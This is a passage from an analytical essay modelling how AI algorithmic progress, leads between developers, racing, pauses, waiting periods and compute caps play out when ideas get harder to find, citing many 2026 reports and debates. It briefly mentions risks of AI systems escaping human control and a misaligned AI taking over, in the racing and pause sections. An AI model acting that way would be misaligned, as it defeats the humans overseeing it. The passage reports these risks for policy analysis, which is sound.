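Suppose people do the research, and the two developers put in equal effort, which doubles every year. The leader starts three months ahead, meaning it had the follower's current algorithms three months earlier. Both add the same amount of research each month, so the gap in cumulative research stays fixed, but the follower needs less time to do that much research as its effort grows. The lag falls to about 1.4 months after a year and three weeks after two. If r = 1 and past effort grew at the same pace, the leader's algorithms are 19% more efficient at the start, 9% after one year and 4%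 after two.

Growing effort shortens the lag, and depletion narrows the efficiency gap. Without depletion, the lag would still shrink, but the leader would stay 19% ahead in efficiency. With depletion and constant effort, the follower would stay three months behind, but the leader's efficiency advantage would keep shrinking.

Now suppose that AI does all the research at each developer, and that both developers have equal stocks of chips. The follower repeats the leader's path three months later, so the lag never changes. The efficiency gap equals the leader's gain over the last three months, which is a factor of 1.2 if efficiency doubles every year, 1.4 if it doubles every six months, and 8 if it doubles every month.

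The gap therefore widens if progress speeds up, which happens when r is above 1. This table shows the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's, assuming no duplication and a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | 3 months after the leader automates its research | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
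| 1.89 | 1.38 | 1.79 | 3.7 |

If r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, a three-month lead hardly changes in a year and a half. It becomes overwhelming in that time only if r is well above 1.

### How far behind the followers are

Real developers do learn from each other. The usual measure of a lag is the time since a leading model first reached the follower's current score. By this measure, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

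The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched an Anthropic model that was 64 days old. A month later it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

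The size of a measured lead depends heavily on the choice of test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, but only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. On the public test GPQA Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek's own technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, puts the lag at three to six months, longer than its chosen benchmarks suggest.

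Estimates of a lag also depend on whether they look back to models already matched or ahead to one not yet matched. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3, released in July, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American models it matched. But the same post forecast that Chinese developers would take 6.6 to 12.5 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has since passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about level with Mythos Preview. That took about seven months, near the short end of the forecast, though Raschka and scaling01 use different indexes.

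All these figures compare public models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, and such delays may grow. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether developers would release models capable of AI research. Half expected developers to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. If that half is right, lags between public models will understate the leaders' advantage once models can do AI research, which is when the advantage matters most.

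### Why followers keep up

Followers are much closer to the leader than they would be if they had to find new algorithms on their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's total research effort, and both companies' efforts grow 2.4-fold a year, Tadepalli's rate. Under Jones's formula, the follower's algorithms would be about 32 months behind, the time its effort takes to grow tenfold. This estimate is rough because compute is only part of research effort, but the measured lags are about a quarter as long or less.

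Epoch AI considers three ways a laboratory with little compute could keep up. The first is to invent better methods faster than its richer rivals. A shortage of chips encourages methods that use less compute, and DeepSeek has found several. But richer laboratories can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

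A rival could also rediscover what the leaders have found. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Once a rival knows that something is possible, it knows which search is worth funding. Even a laboratory that learned the full method on release day might need three months to train its own model. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to search. The leaders copy too, by reading open research and hiring the people who did it.

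The third way is distillation, which a writer at Epoch AI guesses saves several-fold in compute, but probably not tenfold. It doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But small models don't gain all of the original's ability. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale trial and error, which followers have to do themselves.

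MIRI's catch-up rates are another check on the lags. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute can match a given score once the compute needed for it has fallen tenfold. That would take about 25 months at the usual threefold improvement a year, 10 months at 16-fold, and 7 months at 60-fold. The measured lags fit the faster rates, but this is weak confirmation because both measures come from watching later models match earlier scores. A commenter on MIRI's post also objected that some of the matched models, such as Grok and Llama, had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini should be harder.

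### What secrecy protects

Leaders can make their lead last longer by publishing less, but this slows the field as a whole. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compared periods when participants in a field could see the best solutions so far with periods when they couldn't. The open periods produced about 2.3 times as many new records. In a closed field, the leader can keep making small improvements to the best solution, while everyone else has to beat a solution they have never seen.

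*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers will still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. That is less reassuring if AI does the research and r is well above 1, since the leader might gain a great deal before they catch up.

Sharing could even start an acceleration that no single developer could sustain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides how much each improvement helps later research by how much harder it makes the next improvement. If this ratio is above 1, gains amplify, much as a disease spreads when its reproduction number is above 1. When AI does all the research, the ratio equals r in Jones's formula.

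Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7, so neither can keep accelerating alone. If each laboratory's improvements also help the other, adding 0.4 to the ratio, the total is 1.1 and the two accelerate together. If secrecy cuts the 0.4 to 0.2, the total is only 0.9 and they can't keep accelerating. Copying can therefore shrink the leader's advantage while making the race faster.

### Compute as a more durable lead

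Even when everyone knows an idea, it may help some developers more than others. Google published the Transformer, yet the Transformer increased the advantage of having more chips because its gains grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that scale-dependent innovations like this have given developers with more compute a larger benefit than smaller developers.

Secret methods seem to be a less dependable advantage. Mertens and colleagues found that among smaller models, some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. But efficiency also differed by as much as 40-fold between models from the same company, so a company that is efficient on average can't count on each model being efficient. They doubt that any company or country can stay dominant at the frontier without better access to compute.

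Chips would matter even more once AI does the research, because they also determine how many AI researchers a developer can run. If these researchers never duplicated each other's work, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would take ten times as long to make the same progress. With the λ of 0.39 from chess, it would take about 2.5 times as long. In both cases, the lag would grow every month, whether r was above or below 1. Epoch AI expects AI-assisted research to become a bigger advantage for the richest laboratories within a few years, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks it may already be widening the gap between the United States and China.

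A lead can also grow through the wider economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, simulated competition between a leading and a following economy. In the model, a better AI system attracts more use, which provides experience for improving it, and the profits pay for more hardware. Depending on the strength of these effects, the leader's advantage either faded or compounded into extreme dominance, which could happen even without self-improving AI. The follower had a much better chance of preventing dominance if it acted while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it.

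### Whether to race

The strongest argument for racing is that the first developer to automate AI research can turn a small lead into permanent dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the reasoning that after automation, the quality of a developer's AI determines its pace of progress, so any gap can only grow. Under the formula, the gap grows only when r is above 1 or the leader has more chips. With equal chips and r below 1, the gap slowly closes. Ord agrees that self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, but considers that a reason not to pursue self-improvement.

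Copying also has to be slow compared with progress. If the follower can reproduce whatever the leader had three months ago, the lag can't exceed three months. A three-month lag is still an eightfold gap if the leader's efficiency doubles every month. But if the leader needs three months to train each new model, and each model is only twice as efficient as the last, the gap stays at about twofold. A decisive lead therefore requires r well above 1 (or far more chips), room for many more doublings, and a leader that improves much faster than others can copy.

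Another argument is that a lead gives a developer time for safety work, since a developer that is three months ahead can pause for three months without falling behind. This works only if the lead lasts until dangerous systems arrive, though r need not be above 1. Little of the lead may remain by then if rivals copy quickly or if growing effort from outside closes the gap.

Racing to gain a lead also leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Suppose racing brings a dangerous system forward by six months, and rivals follow three months behind. The world then loses six months of preparation, and the leading developer can pause for only three before rivals catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would divert resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Racing looks better if safety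 researchers can learn much more from advanced systems than from today's, or if a reckless rival would otherwise have built the dangerous system first.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how supporters of racing see the choice between racing and holding back. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. If two countries both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race between them. The numbers only show how supporters rank the outcomes, but they help show where the depletion of algorithmic ideas matters.

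The payoffs of 4 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind assume that the lead is decisive. If depletion or copying makes the lead temporary, the country that holds back can catch up, so the first payoff falls and the second rises. Once being left behind is worth more than the 2 a country gets when both race, holding back is the better choice even if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers.

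Their other main objection, which holds even if a lead would be decisive, is that racing raises the risk of several catastrophes, including AI systems that escape human control and wars to stop a rival from getting AGI first. If a country that raced alone faced a 25% chance of a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, its expected payoff would fall from 4 to 3, no better than under mutual restraint. A high r makes the prize larger, but it also leaves less time to notice and correct a dangerous mistake. The two authors accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible because a country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to do the same.

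## What finding a capability gain early is worth

On the mining view, a laboratory that discovers a new method finds something that would have been found later anyway. How much this speeds up later milestones depends on what drives research after the discovery. If the method would otherwise have taken another year of research to find, a milestone three years away might arrive a year early, or only a few weeks early.

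### How long a head start lasts

Suppose people do the research, nobody duplicates anyone's work (λ = 1), and research effort grows 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has since late 2022. In Jones's formula, reaching a given level of technology takes a fixed amount of research, so a find worth a year of today's research reduces what remains by that amount. In three years, the field would do about 12 times as much research per month as it does now (2.3³), and could do that year's work in about a month. A milestone three years away would therefore arrive only about a month early because of the find.

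The table gives the time saved, in months, for milestones at other distances. These are worked examples, not forecasts.

| Time until the milestone | Constant effort | Effort growing 2.3-fold a year, λ = 1 | Effort growing 2.3-fold a year, λ = 0.39 (as in chess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 2 years | 12 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 years | 12 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 years | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Duplication preserves more of the head start because it reduces how much a growing staff speeds up progress. The severity of depletion, β, doesn't change how much is preserved. A milestone takes more or less research depending on β, but once we assume the milestone is three years away, only the growth of effort matters.

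Now suppose that capability grows at a fixed exponential rate regardless of research effort. A discovery that raises AI to the level it would otherwise have reached in a year brings every later milestone forward by a year, because growth continues at the same rate from a higher level. With a growing human staff and λ = 1, a discovery of that size would bring the three-year milestone forward by only about seven weeks.

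Finding the gain a year early also saves a full year if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, whatever the value of r, for the same reason that a lead over an equally equipped rival lasts. If the find also attracts investment, it saves more than a year. For example, with 10% more chips from then on and λ = 1, the remaining two years of progress take about 22 months, so the milestone arrives about 14 months early.

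But the supply of chips grows. If AI does all the research but its chips multiply 2.3-fold a year regardless of the early find, a one-year head start shrinks to seven weeks, as it does with a growing human staff. A head start erodes when people or chips that would have been added anyway do more and more of the work. If an intelligence explosion takes only a few months, the supply of chips hardly grows in that time, and nearly all of the head start remains.

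### The dispute over human feedback

These cases help explain an argument among AI safety researchers in early 2023. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. He saw it as a first step towards solving harder problems, such as overseeing AI on tasks people can't easily judge. Critics thought RLHF had mainly made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer.

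One of Christiano's replies was that other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. Another was that avoiding it would have created a *capability overhang*, meaning capability that existing models and hardware allow but nobody has yet developed. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. Similarly, he would rather have the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because holding back investment now leaves more room for a sudden increase later.

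Christiano's wild guess was that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A commenter thought the effect was much larger, because RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion into AI. Christiano objected that much of this money would have come anyway, and that it made more sense to ask how much money had arrived how much earlier, which applies the mining view to investment. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money aimed directly at advanced AI seemed several times as harmful as other AI spending.

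In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture disputed both of Christiano's replies. It argued that few people worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, so an idea that looked obvious to one researcher might not occur to others for years. Even if someone else would have found it eventually, small gains made early could have large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential until a research direction runs out. And if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would add up.

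Conjecture replied that closing an overhang is itself capability progress. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said that a small group around the text-adventure game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Laboratories then trained models to use it, and capabilities rose. In Conjecture's view, the delay had slowed AI progress considerably.

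Christiano doubted that account. He thought chain-of-thought spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and laboratories adopted it so quickly that the delay had almost no effect. The disagreement is partly about when an idea becomes valuable, since a technique that does nothing for a small model isn't really an overhang until someone builds a larger one.

### Do early gains compound?

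Conjecture illustrated its argument with a graph in which a "small increase" early on brought catastrophe much closer. A commenter who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind pointed out that the increase wasn't small, because it equaled the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time left. The commenter added that exponentials are memoryless, so if a discovery moves an exponential forward by a year, later milestones arrive exactly a year early.

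Another commenter agreed, but suggested that gains might compound under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Doubling capability today would then save more time than doubling it later, because each doubling takes less time than the last. But if the future depends only on the current level of capability, a find that puts AI where it would have been in a year saves exactly a year, and that gain doesn't compound. It would save more only if it also brought in something extra, such as investment.

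So the fixed-rate case supports Conjecture's claim that an early gain isn't lost, but not the stronger claim that it compounds. Christiano thought some of the gain is lost, saying that "faster AI progress now tends to lead to slower AI progress later". This follows from Jones's formula with outside effort and depletion, because a find uses up part of what researchers would have found next.

He guessed that making AI look a year better now would bring later milestones forward by half a year. Better AI would speed up investment, chip-making and the training of new researchers, but by less than a year, since these take time. A simple mixture of the cases gives a similar figure. If research effort is the square root of the product of outside effort and AI labour, with outside effort growing 2.3-fold a year and λ = 1, a year's gain brings forward a milestone three years away by about 4.6 months.

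Christiano also thought that time near the end is worth more, because researchers can then study systems close to the dangerous ones. He guessed that most of the safety community's work in 2023 was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe. If the world loses a year now and gets back half a year later, the trade breaks even when later time is worth twice as much as time now. More generally, if a year's gain brings the milestone forward by x years, later time has to be worth 1/(1 − x) times as much as time now to break even.

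| What drives progress | How far a one-year gain moves a milestone three years away | How much more later time must be worth to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Outside effort growing 2.3-fold a year, λ = 1 | about 7 weeks | 1.16 times |
| Christiano's guess | half a year | 2 times |
| A fixed exponential rate, or AI on fixed chips | 1 year | no ratio is enough |

The top row makes Christiano's argument look stronger than it is, because not all of the recovered time falls near the end. With effort growing 2.3-fold a year, the one-year lead shrinks to about six and a half months within a year of the find, so more than half of the recovered time comes in that first year, when systems are still far from the milestone. If most of the value lies in the last few months, a find made three years earlier adds little to them.

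Christiano thought that faster AI progress had probably switched from net positive to net negative around GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, researchers would have found the easy improvements sooner and would already have been doing larger training runs. Further scaling would then have been slower, leaving more time to respond to the risk. By 2023 he considered acceleration probably harmful, though less harmful than it looked to people who ignored the slowdown that would follow. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind, if really useful safety work turned out to need systems more advanced than those of 2023.

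By November 2026, Christiano's position had become much firmer. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, and he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. If superintelligence is that close, the argument about recovered time has little force, because outside inputs can't grow enough in the time left to erode most of a head start.

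Researchers disagree about how much of the research AI already does. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, while METR guessed 80%. Tadepalli's estimate is lower because a company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive. If Tadepalli is right, growing compute still causes much of the acceleration, so a capability gain found today keeps less of its value over several years than it would if AI had caused nearly all of the acceleration.

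### Safety research and publication

Much safety research also makes AI more capable. Suppose a project advances capabilities as much as a week of research does today. If outside effort grows 2.3-fold a year and λ = 1, a milestone three years away arrives about half a day early. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips and the project puts capability a week ahead, the milestone arrives a week early. The same project could therefore have been easy to justify in 2019 and be much harder to justify now, even if its safety benefits hadn't changed.

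The comparison should still include those benefits. One commenter on Conjecture's post estimated the harm from capability side effects at roughly 1% to 10% of the value of safety research, and favoured a figure near 1%. Avoiding every topic that might raise capabilities could seriously harm safety research, since ruling out 30% of topics would probably do more damage than cutting all safety research by 30%. Conjecture is right that small accelerations add up across researchers, but the safety gains that come with them add up too.

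A laboratory can use an idea it has found whether or not it publishes it. If rivals would have found the same method six months later, publication gives it to them six months early and frees them to look for something else. When the laboratory is already the leader, though, publishing helps it reach the milestone earlier only if others build on the idea and the leader can use their improvements.

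The timing of publication matters too. A scale-dependent idea can be public for years before anyone trains a model large enough to benefit from it. Keeping it secret doesn't delay rivals at first, but they may take a while to find it once their models are large enough.

### What piles up during a pause

A pause does the reverse, giving the world more time at today's level of AI, some of which it may lose later. Suppose a government halts all research on algorithms for a year, but the laboratories' staff and chips keep growing, so that research resumes with 2.3 times the resources. With λ = 1, a milestone that was three years away is delayed by only about six weeks.

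The same pause delays the milestone more if it starts later. If the government waits two years and then halts research for a year, the milestone slips by about six and a half months, because the staff and chips added during the pause have less research left to speed up. If staff and chips also stop growing during the pause, the milestone slips by the full year no matter when the pause begins. So a government that wants a lasting delay has to restrict the inputs to research or act close to the milestone. Waiting until then is risky because nobody knows exactly how close the milestone is.

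Companies would probably not keep hiring researchers during a pause in research. Chips already on order would still arrive, and laboratories could use them as soon as the pause ended. Agents could also work quickly through many of the easy ideas that researchers would otherwise have found in the meantime. Progress just after the pause might therefore be unusually fast. Conjecture quotes Rohin Shah as objecting to slowdowns partly for this reason, since more compute and better algorithms would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) likewise calls it a blunder to halt progress only to resume from a worse position.

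wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, predicts nearly the opposite. Investors would take fright, the momentum behind AI spending would break, and only the slow improvement of chips would remain. For wolajacy, who thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, this is a reason not to pause. For someone who wants more time, it means that a pause could buy more of it than planned. The two objections don't fit together well, because a large hardware overhang needs companies to keep buying chips, and a collapse in investment would stop them.

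Christiano's argument about the value of time also favours pausing late. In the example, a year's pause today gains twelve months at the current level of AI but loses about ten and a half months at higher levels. The pause is a net loss if a month at those higher levels is worth more than about 1.14 months at the current one. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, includes another argument for waiting, which is that "people still won't understand what's at stake" if a pause begins now. The counterargument is that safety research, security and international agreements also take time, and can't all be left to the last few months.

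### A waiting period for new models

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but wants to slow down. One proposal is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Researchers could keep working with their existing models in the meantime. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

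The wait makes what Ord calls the generation time at least 60 days. This hardly delays progress while each generation takes many months, but it does so a great deal if generations would otherwise take a few weeks. Most of the delay should therefore come late, when Christiano thinks time is most valuable.

The modelling roughly fits this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The wait thus adds roughly 1.5 to 3 months to the gap between the two milestones. These estimates are medians from wide distributions, for a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

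*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) runs the same group's model until superintelligence arrives. A 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence is six generations away once self-improvement takes off. If all work stopped during every wait, six 60-day waits would add 360 days and six 14-day waits would add 84. Gould and Bostock's delays are less than half as long because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

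That isn't much by Amodei's own standard. Gould and Bostock quote an earlier essay in which Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and they conclude that the waiting period would not provide that much time. Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

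Anthropic also postponed a pre-training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The difference from the waiting period is what one would expect if researchers keep finding improvements while the run is on hold and can put them into the run when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait that restricts a new model's use but not further training, partly to avoid this kind of algorithmic overhang.

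A limit on compute directly reduces one of the inputs to software progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company in their example starts at 64%. In one formula that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so cutting compute from 64% to 15% with the same labour would roughly halve the pace of progress. If AI running on the capped chips did all the work, labour would fall along with compute, and the pace would drop to less than a quarter of its original level.

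elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, favour combining the two policies, since a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period does more in the long run. A cap leaves an overhang of its own, however. The company would still own the chips it had moved to serving customers and safety research, and if the cap ended, it could quickly turn them back to improving its models.

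## Forecasting AI progress when ideas get harder to find

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to extend the trend line, but under Jones's formula this works only while research effort keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithmic efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, so extending the trend gives another 2.5-fold rise next year, whatever happens to effort. A forecaster who relies on this method will notice a change in hiring, spending or automation only after progress has changed.

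### Forecasting effort first

A better forecast uses the formula to predict progress from effort. The forecaster estimates r from past growth in efficiency and effort, then projects future effort from hiring plans, chip budgets and the likely use of AI labour. In the long run, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, measured in log points. Growth in training compute adds to this, because a model's capability depends on efficiency multiplied by compute.

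Suppose r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, and effort has grown 2.4-fold a year for long enough that efficiency growth has settled at the corresponding rate, about 2.5-fold a year (2.4^1.07). If money or talent then runs short and effort grows only 1.3-fold a year, efficiency growth eventually falls to about 1.3-fold a year as well (1.3^1.07).

Efficiency growth falls gradually after hiring slows, because the laboratories still have the same researchers and chips and the next idea is no harder to find than it was the day before. Efficiency keeps rising at almost the old pace at first, so ideas also keep getting harder to find at almost the old pace, but effort no longer grows fast enough to compensate. The table shows the result with no duplication (λ = 1).

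| Year after the slowdown | Efficiency gain during the year | Total gain so far | Total gain on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2 | 1.7-fold | 3.6-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 3 | 1.6-fold | 5.6-fold | 17-fold |
| 4 | 1.5-fold | 8.3-fold | 42-fold |
| 5 | 1.4-fold | 12-fold | 108-fold |

After five years, the old trend line is about nine times too high. But a forecaster who assumed growth would immediately drop to 1.3-fold a year would expect only a fourfold gain, about a third of the actual gain.

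Half of the fall in the growth rate happens within about a year, but would take about 2.6 years with the λ of 0.39 from chess.

The same delay applies when effort speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Revenue pays for researchers and chips, though it isn't a direct measure of research effort. If research effort has sped up too, some of the resulting progress has yet to arrive.

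### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this approach to time horizons. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency follows Jones's formula with compute for experiments as the only kind of research effort. In log points, this gives

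growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)

The factor of 0.454 means that doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. In this model, slower growth in compute leaves less compute for training and also slows the search for better methods. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

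Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and time horizon on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same methods but differ in training compute, so their time horizons should lie on a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. They mostly did over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the line levelled off somewhat at the top.

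The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. A model with a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The delays also grow if the levelling off is real. For week-long tasks, for example, the delay rises from two years to seven.

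They ignored the delay in adjustment because compute has been growing so quickly that half of any adjustment takes only months. This is reasonable for the past, but adjustment takes longer once growth has slowed, so their forecast may show progress slowing somewhat too early.

A bigger limitation is that AI labour can't speed up research in this model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. The forecast applies if chips are the bottleneck, but it would be far too slow if AI labour can make up for missing chips.

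In the model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, each gain in efficiency is also harder than the last. But AI can improve research both by getting more experiments done and by bringing better *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A laboratory with better taste gets more from the same number of experiments.

A simplified model shows how better research taste could offset the depletion of ideas. Suppose the number of experiments stays fixed, but each doubling of efficiency (A) doubles the average experiment's contribution m times. Research effort then grows as A^m, and progress speeds up if r × m is greater than 1. With an r of 1.07, m would only have to exceed 0.93. Nobody has measured m well, so anyone using such a model has to guess one of its most important numbers.

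### Three measurements from 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) made a deliberately naive extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, month-long tasks were 4.8 years away, in 2029. From a time horizon of 27 hours, a working month of about 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away. That would take until about September 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or until the first half of 2028 if each takes 218 days.

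METR staff also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic said it redacted key evidence to avoid helping other developers.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's older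 scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. The capability index of a company in this position should keep rising in roughly a straight line.

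The table shows what Jones's formula predicts for measurements like these in three situations.

| Situation | Time horizons | A company's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion with constant effort and compute | Each doubling takes longer than the last | Rises more slowly every year |
| Outside effort grows faster than before | Doublings get shorter, then settle at a new pace | Speeds up after a delay, following hiring and spending |
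| AI labour feeds back into research | Doublings get shorter even if outside effort keeps its old pace | Speeds up by more than hiring and spending can explain |

None of the three measurements shows the slowdown in the first row, but this isn't evidence against depletion, because effort has never been constant. Depletion also predicts a steady pace like Google's for a company whose effort grows steadily. If AI has added to that effort, it may only have made up for ideas getting harder to find.

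The faster growth in time horizons fits both of the other rows. For Anthropic, the evidence leans towards feedback, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. *Over eight months of progress in two* had suggested that the jump in capability with Mythos Preview might have come from an unusually large training run, in which case progress could slow down again with later models. METR's conclusion weakens that suggestion. But METR thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, and Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration to growing compute for experiments than METR does.

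How long the faster pace lasts will be more informative than how much faster it is. Suppose AI lets a laboratory improve its algorithms twice as fast, with r still at 1.07 and no duplication. At first, this takes twice the effort the laboratory would otherwise have had, but it also uses up ideas twice as fast. By the formula, keeping up the doubled pace takes 4.7 times the effort after one year and 11 times after two. The speed-up from a single jump in AI's usefulness would therefore fade, so a doubling that lasts several years would be strong evidence that AI's contribution keeps growing.

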